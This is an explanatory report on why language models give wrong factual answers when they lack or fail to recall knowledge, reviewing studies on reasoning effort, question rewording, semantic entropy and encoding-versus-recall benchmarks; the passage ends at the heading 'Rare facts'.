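# How Reasoning Steps and Question Wording Affect a Language Model's Answers When It Lacks the Knowledge

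## What it means for a language model not to know something

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. When people ask for facts, the models often give definite answers to questions they cannot answer correctly. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a false or invented statement presented as fact.

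Many newer models write out some reasoning before they answer, and experiments have produced conflicting results on whether this helps. This report covers whether reasoning makes unreliable answers more or less likely when a model lacks the knowledge, and whether it matters how many steps a question needs or how it is worded.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source model, for Adam Kalai's date of birth and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. Each answer looked plausible, and someone who had asked only once would have had no reason to doubt it.

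### Where an answer comes from

A model's parameters are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine its output. Developers set them mainly through pretraining, in which the model is trained to predict the next word across a huge body of text. These numbers hold whatever the model retains about the world. A closed-book question is one that the model must answer from its parameters alone, without search or documents.

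To answer a question, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This procedure always yields a next token, and it has no separate step for checking whether the model has the fact. A model asked for a date can therefore give one even if training left no trace of the right date. The model produces "I don't know" in the same way, as a sequence of tokens with its own probability.

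OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the Kalai paper, contrasts spelling with a pet's birthday. Large models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text. No pattern predicts a birthday, so a model can learn what an answer about a birthday looks like without learning the date, which is why its errors are so fluent.

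Kalai and colleagues turn this into a mathematical bound. They imagine using the model's own probabilities to sort statements into valid and invalid ones, where half the statements are true and half are random errors. A model that sorts badly must also generate errors:

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how poorly calibrated the model's probabilities are, which is usually small after pretraining. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is also tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A related result is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product, because developers can train the model further to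 decline to answer. But most tests give no credit for declining, and Kalai and colleagues argue that this rewards guessing.

A language model that lacks the facts can still produce text in the right form. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models and model variants for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. Qwen3 8B, a small model, used only 62 different first-author surnames across 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. The instructions asked for a list without commentary, which left little room for a model to say it knew of no references. Still, the failures were not random, since model size and the amount of published work on a topic together explained 60% of the variation in quality among 16 models from four families.

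In this field, reasoning, which some papers call thinking, means text that a model generates before its final answer. A user can ask for it in the prompt (chain-of-thought prompting), and developers train reasoning models to produce long stretches of it by default. Users can switch it on or off in hybrid models. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) uses hybrid models because the parameters stay the same in both modes, so any difference in the answers comes from the mode and not from different knowledge.

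Reasoning effort is a setting or budget that controls how much a model reasons. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) describes several versions. Some models accept a level such as low or high, and others accept a number of tokens. With certain open models, researchers add the word "Wait" each time the model is about to stop. In a closed-book test, the model generates the extra reasoning from the same parameters as the answer. This reasoning may help the model recall a fact stored in them, but the model cannot look anything up.

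### Four situations that go by the same name

A model that wrongly answers "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" may never have learned that the band was Oasis, or it may have the fact in its parameters but fail to recall it from that question. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to separate the two causes, which look identical from outside. A model may correctly say where Oasis first played and yet fail to name the band when asked about the club. Missing knowledge calls for more training data or a larger model, while failed recall might only call for a better way of asking. The Smith experiment cannot tell the two apart, so a missing reference may be one that the model never learned or one that it learned but did not produce.

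A model can sometimes produce a fact under some wordings but not others. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) followed individual facts through the training of OLMo-3-7B, a model whose developers publish its intermediate versions. They tested each fact in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If the model kept each fact in one place, a fact it could produce in one format should also appear in any other format it had mastered. In 47.9% of the cases that could test this prediction, the fact did not appear when expected.

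They then looked inside related models for the parameters behind each fact in each format. In a representative set of results, on countries and their official languages, switching off the parameters behind these facts in one format cut accuracy in that format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same facts in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by no more than 8%. These results fit poorly with the common picture of a model as a database from which questions retrieve facts. They are weaker evidence about small changes of phrasing, because moving from an open question to multiple choice changes the task, and the study averaged over paraphrases within each format.

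In the remaining situation, the question can't be answered as put, whatever the model has learned. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without saying what the dog weighs. Other questions concern the future or have a false premise, meaning that they take something untrue for granted. The right response is abstention, which means declining to give a definite answer, whether by saying "I don't know", asking for the missing detail or pointing out the mistake.

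An unanswerable question is one that nobody could answer as worded, while an unknown question has an answer that a particular model cannot give reliably.

### The knowledge-boundary categories

*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey by Li and colleagues, gives a more formal scheme with three nested boundaries. The outermost contains all human knowledge that can be expressed as a question and answer. The second contains the part of it that a given model holds in its parameters, and the innermost contains the part that the model demonstrates on the wordings someone has tried. Li and colleagues place a piece of knowledge by checking whether the model gives the right answer a probability above some threshold ε.

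| Category in the survey | Condition | Situation it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-agnostic known | Above ε on every wording tested | The model answers reliably |
| Prompt-sensitive known | Above ε on at least one possible wording, below ε on at least one tested | The fact is stored, but some or all of the questions tried fail to produce it |
| Model-specific unknown | Below ε on every possible wording | The model never learned the fact |
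| Model-agnostic unknown | No valid question-and-answer pair exists | No answer exists |

The scheme groups the "lost key", a fact the model has stored but cannot recall, with the fact it recalls only under some wordings. This is reasonable because the two differ only in how hard it is to find a wording that works. One failed question is weak evidence that a model never learned a fact, since proving that would require trying every possible wording. Similarly, a model that answers correctly under every wording tested may still fail under another.

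The last category works for a question about life on other planets, but it works badly for the question about the dog's weight, which the owner could easily answer, and for a question with a false premise that any informed person would spot.

Much of the early testing nevertheless began with unanswerable questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) collected 1,032 of them from websites such as Quora, keeping only those that three analysts independently judged unanswerable, and mixed them with 2,337 ordinary ones. GPT-4 scored 75.47% and humans scored 84.93% on F1, a measure that rewards catching the unanswerable questions without flagging the others. Both scores come from samples of 100 questions, and the human score is based on two volunteers.

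*Knowledge of Knowledge* (Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues, 2023) followed with 3,437 questions written by crowd workers in six categories, including future events, unsolved problems and false assumptions. GPT-4 reached an F1 score of 0.762. Extra training on such questions raised the score of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model from 0.545 to 0.788, though the trained models became slightly less accurate on ordinary questions.

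These scores may overstate the models' ability, because many of the questions, such as whether one would rather go into space or to the bottom of the sea, are recognizable as unanswerable from their subject alone. When Kirichenko and colleagues later tested a much wider range of questions, those with no known answer were the only kind that leading models handled well. *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, has a similar weakness. It includes 240 questions with no supported answer, many about invented names and events. The team found that a simple classifier using only words and letter patterns could distinguish these from real questions almost perfectly, so a model that declines them may be reacting to their wording.

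### Testing and scoring

Most studies judge what a model knows from its behaviour. Calderon and colleagues test each fact with four questions, two in each direction (from the band to the club and from the club to the band), with different phrasings. The model answers every question eight times, with some randomness in how it selects words. A second language model then acts as grader and compares each answer with the correct one. The grade for a question is

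g = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

and the model counts as knowing the fact only if g exceeds 0.5 on all four questions. Repetition guards against a lucky guess, and rewording guards against a fact that surfaces under one phrasing only. It is a strict rule, and a looser one would credit the same model with more knowledge. The formula also ignores declined answers, so it measures knowledge and not caution. (To find out whether a fact is stored at all, the researchers use a separate test that supplies the text leading up to it.)

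Graders make mistakes too. Zhao and colleagues checked 300 of their grader's labels by hand and disagreed with two. Abstention can be harder to recognise. The grader in AbstentionBench, a small Llama model, was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also train a small classifier, called an internal probe, to predict from the model's activations whether an answer is right.

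Instructions also affect the results. Meng and colleagues count a response as reliable if the model answers correctly or declines a question that has no supported answer. Changing the prompt shifted the share of reliable responses by as much as 16 percentage points for Llama-3-8B. Some of the prompts required an answer, so this shift need not mean that the model had access to more or fewer facts.

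The most important choice when comparing levels of reasoning is how to count declined answers. The invented figures below describe one model answering the same 100 questions at two levels of reasoning effort.

| Invented example | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 45 |
| Wrong | 20 | 40 |
| Declined | 40 | 15 |
| Accuracy (right, out of all questions) | 40% | 45% |
| Hallucination ratio (wrong, out of all questions) | 20% | 40% |
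| Errors among attempted answers | 33% | 47% |

At high effort the model attempts 25 more questions than at low effort, and gets 5 more right and 20 more wrong. Reasoning therefore improves accuracy but also doubles the hallucination ratio. Which setting is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point and declining earns nothing, low effort scores higher when a wrong answer loses more than a quarter of a point.

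Real results can look much like this. OpenAI compares two of its reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined 1%. Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini wins. (These are different models, so the gap does not isolate the effect of reasoning.)

A model that often declines to answer does not necessarily have good judgement either. In the Know2Guess tests, Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched off declined every question that had no supported answer, but it also declined 36% of the questions that had one. Reasoning does not always make a model more likely to answer. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini left more questions unattempted than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did. OpenAI suggested that reasoning might help a model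 recognise when it does not know.

### Steps in the question, length of the reasoning

The number of reasoning steps depends on the question, and a question that takes more steps is not necessarily harder. For example, "What is the capital of France?" takes one step, while "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" takes two, because the model must first identify the country. Researchers call these single-hop and multi-hop questions.

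The length of the reasoning depends on the model and its settings, and it can grow even when the question stays the same. On SimpleQA, Zhao and colleagues raised the average reasoning of GPT-5 mini from about 300 tokens to about 3,300 by changing the effort setting. Most questions of this type need only one step. In SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned-up subset, 903 of the 1,000 questions are labeled single-hop.

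Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that reasoning helped more with complex questions than with simple ones in that subset, although it should if it works mainly by breaking questions into parts. However, the complex group was small and the estimates were imprecise. A firmer test would need simple and complex versions of the same question.

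## The view that unstable answers reveal missing knowledge

A person who knows who wrote a song will usually give the same name however the question is put. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Knowing What LLMs DO NOT Know*, apply this idea to language models. If a model gives contradictory answers to the same question in different words, they conclude that it does not know the answer. (They are a different team from Zhao, Hooi and Ng, who studied reasoning effort.)

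In one of their examples, ChatGPT named Ravi Shankar Sharma when asked who had written the lyrics of the Indian patriotic song "Kadam Kadam Badhaye Ja", but Pyarelal Santoshi when asked who the lyricist was. The correct answer is Vanshidhar Shukla.

This view is plausible because of how models generate text. If training has left a strong trace of the right name, that name should remain the most probable answer under any reasonable wording. If training has left no trace, many names may be about equally probable, and a small change in wording can decide which one the model gives. Whatever the cause, two incompatible answers cannot both be right, so anyone can spot a problem without knowing the correct answer, which is useful when nobody has checked it. It is harder to tell whether an unreliable answer also means that the model lacks the knowledge.

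### How the method works

The model itself writes ten rewordings of each factual question, and the researchers discard any that it judges to have a different meaning from the original. For multiple-choice questions they only reorder the options, and for arithmetic problems they only change people's names, since a freer rewording could alter a number or a logical relation. When they checked samples of the factual rewordings by hand, 93% to 95% kept the original meaning.

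The model answers each version with greedy decoding, which means that it always selects the most probable next token. This keeps randomness to a minimum, so differences between answers should come from the wording. The researchers then compare the answers in pairs. They match multiple-choice and numerical answers directly, and for other answers they ask the model whether the two are the same or contradict each other. The first score is

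consistency = (other answers that agree with the original answer) / (n − 1)

where the original answer is the one given to the original question and n is the number of answers. Next, an algorithm sorts the answers into clusters. It takes them one at a time, compares each with a random member of every existing cluster, and starts a new cluster if nothing matches. The second score is the entropy of the clusters, a measure of how scattered the answers are:

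entropy = −Σ (nₖ/n) × ln(nₖ/n)

Here nₖ is the number of answers in cluster k. (The paper's formula omits the minus sign, though its text treats higher entropy as more scattered, which requires one.)

Suppose there are ten answers to the question about the song, including the original one. Six give one name, three give a second and one gives a third. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Ten identical answers would score 0 and ten different ones about 2.30. If the original answer is one of the six, five of the other nine match it, so its consistency is 5/9, or about 0.56. If it is the one that matches no other, its consistency is 0, but the entropy is the same. Neither score depends on which name is correct, and the six matching answers could all be wrong.

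The last ingredient is atypicality, which measures how unusual the question's wording is for the model:

A(q) = −Σ ln P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The question's negative log-likelihood adds up the negative log of the probability the model assigns to each token xₜ, given the tokens before it. The idea is that a model handles wording less well when it is unlike the training text. The researchers also use a version divided by the number of tokens. They could not get the necessary probabilities for ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they used only consistency and entropy for those models.

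A small classifier combines the scores into one prediction. Training it requires questions with known answers, so the method is not fully self-contained. However, adding the scores with equal weights did nearly as well, with results at most 5.4 points lower.

### How well it finds wrong answers

Zhao and colleagues tested four models on six sets of questions. They measured PR-AUC, the area under a curve that plots precision (the share of flagged answers that are wrong) against recall (the share of wrong answers that are flagged). Scoring answers at random gives a PR-AUC roughly equal to the share of wrong answers, so the figures are only comparable within one model and one set of questions. The results for ChatGPT were as follows.

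| Questions | Random | Resampling | SelfCheckGPT | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science) | 10.78 | 14.24 | 23.60 | 40.86 |
| CommonsenseQA | 22.49 | 25.96 | 39.38 | 40.23 |
| GSM-8K (arithmetic) | 11.77 | 52.71 | 21.14 | 56.29 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 17.94 | 30.50 | 25.68 | 28.18 |
| FaVIQ (factual) | 45.96 | 57.09 | 52.26 | 59.65 |
| ComQA (factual) | 27.05 | 31.76 | 39.56 | 42.86 |

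Resampling means asking a model the same question ten times, with some randomness in how it chooses its words, and checking whether the answers agree. SelfCheckGPT, an earlier method, compares the sentences in an answer with those in resampled answers.

Rewording does best on five of the six sets, but its lead over the better alternative is sometimes small. It does worse than resampling on SVAMP, both for ChatGPT and for GPT-4 (24.78 against 25.99). With Llama 2, it does much worse on both factual sets, where missing knowledge should matter most (39.83 against 59.16 on FaVIQ and 52.36 against 65.34 on ComQA).

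It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from rewording. For the two open models, Vicuna-13B and Llama 2, the full method includes atypicality, which plain resampling lacks. When the researchers added atypicality to resampling, rewording still did better on all six sets for Vicuna but did worse on four of the six for Llama 2. Oddly, the random scores for these two models mostly match the share of right answers instead of wrong ones, which suggests that the figures measure how well each method picks out questions the model can answer.

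Rewording costs more too. For a factual question put to GPT-4, the researchers paid about 9 cents, compared with about 5 cents for resampling.

### What the "unknown" questions had in common

Zhao and colleagues also looked for features shared by the questions whose answers models did not know. They classed a question as unknown if the model answered it incorrectly, so lucky guesses were counted as knowledge and slips on familiar facts as ignorance. We can use the comparison to see which kinds of questions models get wrong, but not whether a missing fact is the reason.

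The evidence on popularity fits the missing-knowledge view best. Google returned 7,497k results for unknown questions against 10,929k for known ones, and Bing returned 1,255k against 2,647k. A model has had fewer chances to learn a fact that few pages mention. Smith and colleagues also found that the amount of published work on a topic helped predict the quality of references. But the paper reports no measure of spread, so a few very popular subjects may account for much of the gap.

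The researchers also say that unknown questions tend to need more reasoning steps. In one example, a restaurant takes six reservations a night, each for two $5 meals and a $5 bottle of wine, and opens two days a week. The right total is $180 a week, but ChatGPT gave $240 when the owner was called Tom and $108 when he was called Kanan. The answers are unstable, but it is unclear what knowledge ChatGPT lacked, since the question supplies every number and the rest is simple arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues use "not know" broadly enough to include failing to understand a question. That definition covers this case, but it makes instability weaker evidence that a fact is absent from the model's parameters.

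The next feature the paper lists is distracting details. One problem gives the number of cards Nell had before she gave some away, although the question is only about the cards she has left. In another, a performer steps onto a "launch platform", and the wrong options include Cape Canaveral. The paper gives two examples of extra steps and two of distractors, but doesn't count how often either occurs in the questions ChatGPT got right. Later experiments that vary the steps or add irrelevant details to the same problem provide much better evidence.

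Finally, unknown questions had a higher average negative log-likelihood (228.4 against 204.0 for Vicuna-13B, and 202.4 against 185.1 for Llama 2). The researchers take this to mean that their wording was less typical. But the figures are far too large to be per-token averages. They appear to be sums, which grow with every word. If each token adds about 4 nats, six extra tokens would explain the whole gap for Vicuna. Problems with more steps also tend to be longer, so this may not be a separate finding. Dividing by length would help show whether length explains the gap, but the paper does not report that comparison.

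### Semantic entropy

The best-known method of this kind keeps the question's wording fixed. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) ask a model the same question ten times and group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. They then compute the entropy over these groups, much as in the song example.

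Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed over exact wordings. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy can still group answers incorrectly. When a model sometimes gave the full date of a satellite television launch and sometimes only the year, the method treated these as different answers and raised a false alarm.

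Farquhar and colleagues make a narrower claim than Zhao and colleagues do. They say their method detects arbitrary errors, which change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. It is not meant to catch errors a model makes consistently, for example because its training data contained a common misconception.

Resampling and rewording can also produce different results from the same model. Zhao and colleagues chose rewording partly because they expected resampling to become less useful as developers trained models further to match human preferences. In *Just rephrase it!*, Yang and Chen (2024) also measured agreement across rewordings, which they produced with a few simple rules. They found that the resulting confidence estimates matched accuracy better than their baseline's did.

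### Unstable answers to questions the model can answer

An example from Farquhar and colleagues poses a problem for the missing-knowledge view. When asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes answered KRAS G12D. The correct answer may have been a lucky guess, but the model may instead have stored the fact and failed to produce it consistently.

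Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, base their classification on the second possibility. They repeat a question with different wordings, instructions and sampling settings, taking care not to add hints. If any version brings out the right answer, they say that the model has access to the knowledge. If every version produces a confident wrong answer, they say that the knowledge is probably absent or out of reach. They put cases in which the model expresses uncertainty, and never answers correctly, in a separate category. (They call errors that survive every version "confabulations", the word that Farquhar and colleagues use for errors that vary.)

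Kim and colleagues draw almost the opposite inference from Zhao and colleagues. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly, but three of nine rewordings get the correct answer. Zhao and colleagues would take the disagreement as a sign that the model does not know the answer, while Kim and colleagues would say that it does. Both would conclude that the model does not know if all ten wordings produced different wrong answers.

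Their test is lenient, though. Among the questions counted as accessible, a Gemma model answered the typical one correctly on only 17% of its 30 wordings, and a Llama model on 13%. Guessing could produce some of these successes. A model choosing at random among ten plausible names would have about a 96% chance of picking the right one at least once in 30 independent tries. Kim and colleagues rule out hints by showing that their rewordings add almost no information about the answer, but lucky guesses remain possible. Calderon and colleagues use a much stricter rule.

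Kim and colleagues have some practical evidence for their distinction. In tests of 14 existing methods, techniques for correcting errors worked far better when some wording had already produced the right answer. This is partly expected, because the test selects errors that a change of prompt can fix. The result is also a reason to try a few rewordings before concluding that a fact is missing, which researchers often fail to do. Among 91 papers on hallucination, 15% concluded that models needed outside knowledge, and most of these had never checked whether a different wording, instruction or sampling setting would remove the error. About ten rewordings are usually enough to give a stable label, although more can produce a right answer.

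An average can hide instability of either kind. Calderon and colleagues found no overall effect of phrasing, but gains on some questions can cancel losses on others. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) shuffled the order of the options in Med-HALT, a set of medical multiple-choice questions. The accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model stayed close to 35%, with a standard deviation of 0.42 points, yet its answer changed on about 60% of the questions. Llama 3 8B Instruct was almost equally accurate but changed its answer on only 31%. Guessing and reacting to the position of an option would both produce such changes, so shuffling cannot distinguish between them.

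### Wrong answers that stay the same

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses errors that a model repeats every time, and this gap has turned out to be large. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared a model's greedy answer with 15 random samples and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. They tested nine models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If this pattern continues, the errors that remain as models grow will increasingly be ones that repeated sampling cannot detect.

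The team then tested detection methods on four models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. This drop follows almost directly from the definition, since semantic entropy is low when answers agree. A more informative result is that methods based on the probability of an answer, or on asking the model whether its answer is true, also did worse on self-consistent errors.

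Training can make answers more uniform. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers, right or wrong, fell into one cluster. In a smaller comparison, this happened on 1.0% of questions with the base version of Qwen3-14B and on 28.5% with the version trained to follow instructions. The figure was 5.5% for a small Llama 3.2 model and 1.0% for Mistral-7B, so the results support the worry that resampling would become less useful, but only for some models.

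The type of question also matters. Ganesh and colleagues found that most errors on TruthfulQA were the same under every prompt, while errors on Med-HALT varied much more. They also examined four detection scores on three sets of questions. The scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but between right and wrong answers in only 6. The researchers conclude that detectors find inconsistency rather than error. That is a little strong, since the scores did separate right from wrong answers in half the comparisons, but on TruthfulQA none of the four did so significantly.

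A stable wrong answer does not prove that the model lacks the fact. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) took questions that a model had repeatedly answered correctly and placed a short introduction before each one. In one introduction, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, two students called Alice and Bob are taking a test. Some answers became wrong, and the model gave between 10% and 40% of these wrong answers with high certainty, on measures including semantic entropy. The Alice and Bob text may invite errors because it contains deliberate spelling mistakes and advice to guess, but the child's request contains neither. *HACK* (2025), a later study of such errors, puts the share with high certainty at 9% to 43%. Both studies also found many correct answers with low certainty.

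Long answers add another difficulty, because a model continues from what it has already written. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured semantic entropy on false claims in long answers from four small Qwen3 models. Entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on those that began a run. The claims that followed another were nearly four times as numerous as those that began a run. Once a false statement is in the text, the next one may follow naturally from it, so the model's answers vary less.

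### A second model, and tests on reasoning models

Different models often make different mistakes, so a second model can help catch errors that the first repeats. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues improved detection by adding signals from a second model. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) proposes an approach that uses less computation, consulting a second model only when the first model's answers show a moderate level of agreement. However, the second model would never check an error that the first repeats every time.

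For reasoning models, the results depend heavily on how researchers measure agreement. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, tested six of them. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that usually take two steps, standard semantic entropy scored between 52 and 56, where 50 is chance, on the five models it could be run on. On Qwen2.5-14B, an ordinary model, it scored 70 when the model answered directly and 77 when the prompt asked it to reason first. So reasoning alone does not explain the low scores on reasoning models.

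Other ways of comparing the same final answers worked much better. Two methods that use embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, scored between 73 and 78 on the six reasoning models. The answers evidently still contained a useful signal that standard semantic entropy did not capture. Wang and colleagues then added checks on the reasoning itself, including whether different samples reached their answers by compatible steps, and raised the scores to between 77 and 81. In one case, three of four samples mentioned New York City in their answers but reached those answers through different and often false claims.

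*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compares agreement with a simpler signal, the confidence a model states when asked. It covers three reasoning models and 17 tasks, mostly multiple-choice. The table shows average AUROC on a scale where 50 is chance.

| Signal | Mathematics | Other science and technical subjects | Humanities |
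|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one sample | 71.3 | 73.8 | 68.5 |
| Agreement, eight samples | 79.4 | 75.5 | 71.3 |
| Stated confidence, eight samples | 81.4 | 78.3 | 72.6 |
| Both combined, two samples | 84.2 | 80.2 | 74.9 |

Agreement between repeated answers therefore still helps, but asking twice and combining agreement with the model's stated confidence works better than asking eight times and using either signal alone. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that combining repeated samples beat a single statement of confidence in most settings. It also found that when a model is usually right, a few stray answers can make its confidence look too low.

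Both studies of reasoning models sampled repeatedly from one wording, so they do not test whether rewording the question would work better. Del and colleagues compared low and high reasoning effort in one model, gpt-oss-20b, and found that agreement among its answers predicted correctness less well at high effort.

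## The view that most errors are failures to recall stored facts

A model that gives a wrong answer, or several conflicting ones, may still have the right answer stored in its parameters. Calderon and colleagues, at Google Research, argue that this is now usually true of leading models, at least for facts from Wikipedia. They separate two abilities that ordinary accuracy scores combine. A model has encoded a fact if it can reproduce it in a context close to its training text. It recalls the fact if it can also answer questions about it without that context.

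### The benchmark and its two tests

The researchers built WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts with ten questions each. They started with 10,000 Wikipedia pages and had Gemini 2.5 Pro pick out facts that had a single answer, would not change over time and were hard to guess from the preceding text. The same model wrote the questions and checked them using Google Search. The researchers dropped a fact if any of its questions had several possible answers. They also reviewed 237 facts by hand because four leading models had all failed the same question about them, and removed 43 as faulty.

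Each fact links a subject to an object that comes later in the source text. For example, one article says that three former members of Friends Again formed the band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The ten questions about this fact follow.

| What it tests | Number | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 2 | The article's text, cut off just before Paterson's name, and the same text ending in a question about the bassist |
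| Knowledge, direct | 2 | Who was the bassist? (one wording close to the article, one conversational) |
| Knowledge, reverse | 2 | Which band did Paterson form? (again in two wordings) |
| Recognition | 4 | The four knowledge questions with four options each |

Each question gets the grade g described earlier, the share of gradable answers that are correct. The two definitions are then:

encoded: g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two encoding questions

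known: g(q) > 0.5 for every one of the four knowledge questions

The difference between "at least one" and "every one" is deliberate, because one success is enough to show that the fact is stored. The researchers always test encoding with reasoning switched off, because a model that reasons might work out the answer from other facts. They test knowledge with and without reasoning. They collected about 4.5 million responses from 13 models, with eight answers to each question.

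### One fact, five profiles

Take the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. An encoding test would give the model a text about Oasis that stops just before the name of the club. The knowledge questions would ask where Oasis first played and which band first played at the Boardwalk. Depending on the results, the fact falls into one of five profiles:

- Direct recall: the model completes the text and answers all four questions without reasoning.
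- Recall with reasoning: it completes the text, but can only answer all four questions when it reasons first.
- Recall failure: it completes the text, but fails at least one question in both modes.
- Encoding failure: it cannot complete the text, and fails at least one question in both modes.
- Inference without encoding: it cannot complete the text, but answers all four questions when it reasons. It might work out the answer from the facts that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played.

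The label "recall failure" covers both a model that gets three of the four questions right and one that gets none right. Zhao, Yan and colleagues, who use rewording to detect ignorance, would probably agree that neither model knows the answer. The disagreement is over whether the fact is missing from the parameters.

### How much the models store and recall

The table shows the share of facts in each profile for six of the 13 models.

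| Model | Direct recall | Recall with reasoning | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% | 6.8% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% | 23.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10.4% | 3.6% | 28.9% | 56.7% | 0.4% |
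| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% | 85.2% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They could not directly recall 26% to 34% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and they still could not recall 11% to 12% with reasoning. Most of the smallest Gemma model's failures were on facts it had not encoded, but Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 87% of the facts it never recalled.

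Some of this gap comes from the definitions. The blog post *When a Model Gets a Fact Wrong* (2026) points out that a lenient test of storage and a strict test of recall will always produce a difference. GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, but all four questions for only about 65%. So around half of its direct-recall failures count as failures only because the test also requires correct answers to the reverse questions. Someone who asks GPT-5 one direct question about an encoded fact will get a wrong answer much less often than the headline figure suggests.

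The encoding test could also overcount encoded facts if the surrounding text gives the answer away. Gemma 3 1B read the same passages and completed only 14% of the facts, which suggests that the text usually doesn't. But stronger models are better at guessing from context, so some of their correct completions may still be guesses. The main pattern does not depend on the 0.5 threshold, since the leading models still encoded nearly all the facts when the researchers raised it to 0.99.

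Calderon and colleagues' table suggests that larger Gemma models are better at recalling what they store, although the paper's conclusion is that larger models store more without necessarily recalling it better. Among the facts each model had encoded, the share it recalled directly was 6% for the 1B model, 24% for the 4B, 37% for the 12B and 47% for the 27B. Recall failures make up a larger share of all facts in the larger models mainly because the small models have encoded so few facts to begin with. In this family, both encoding and recall improved with size, but recall remained much weaker than encoding.

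Smith and colleagues, who tested models on scholarly references, offer a possible explanation for why size would help with both. A model has to represent many more facts than it has separate dimensions to put them in, so the facts overlap and interfere with each other. On their account, a model recalls fact i when

sᵢ > 1/√N

where sᵢ is the strength of the fact's signal, which grows with how often the fact appears in training, and N is the number of dimensions available for storing facts. A weak signal may be present but lost in the interference, and a larger model has less interference. This is only a rough account that fits their results. Their experiment had no separate test of encoding, so it can't show how many of the missing references were stored.

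### Rare facts

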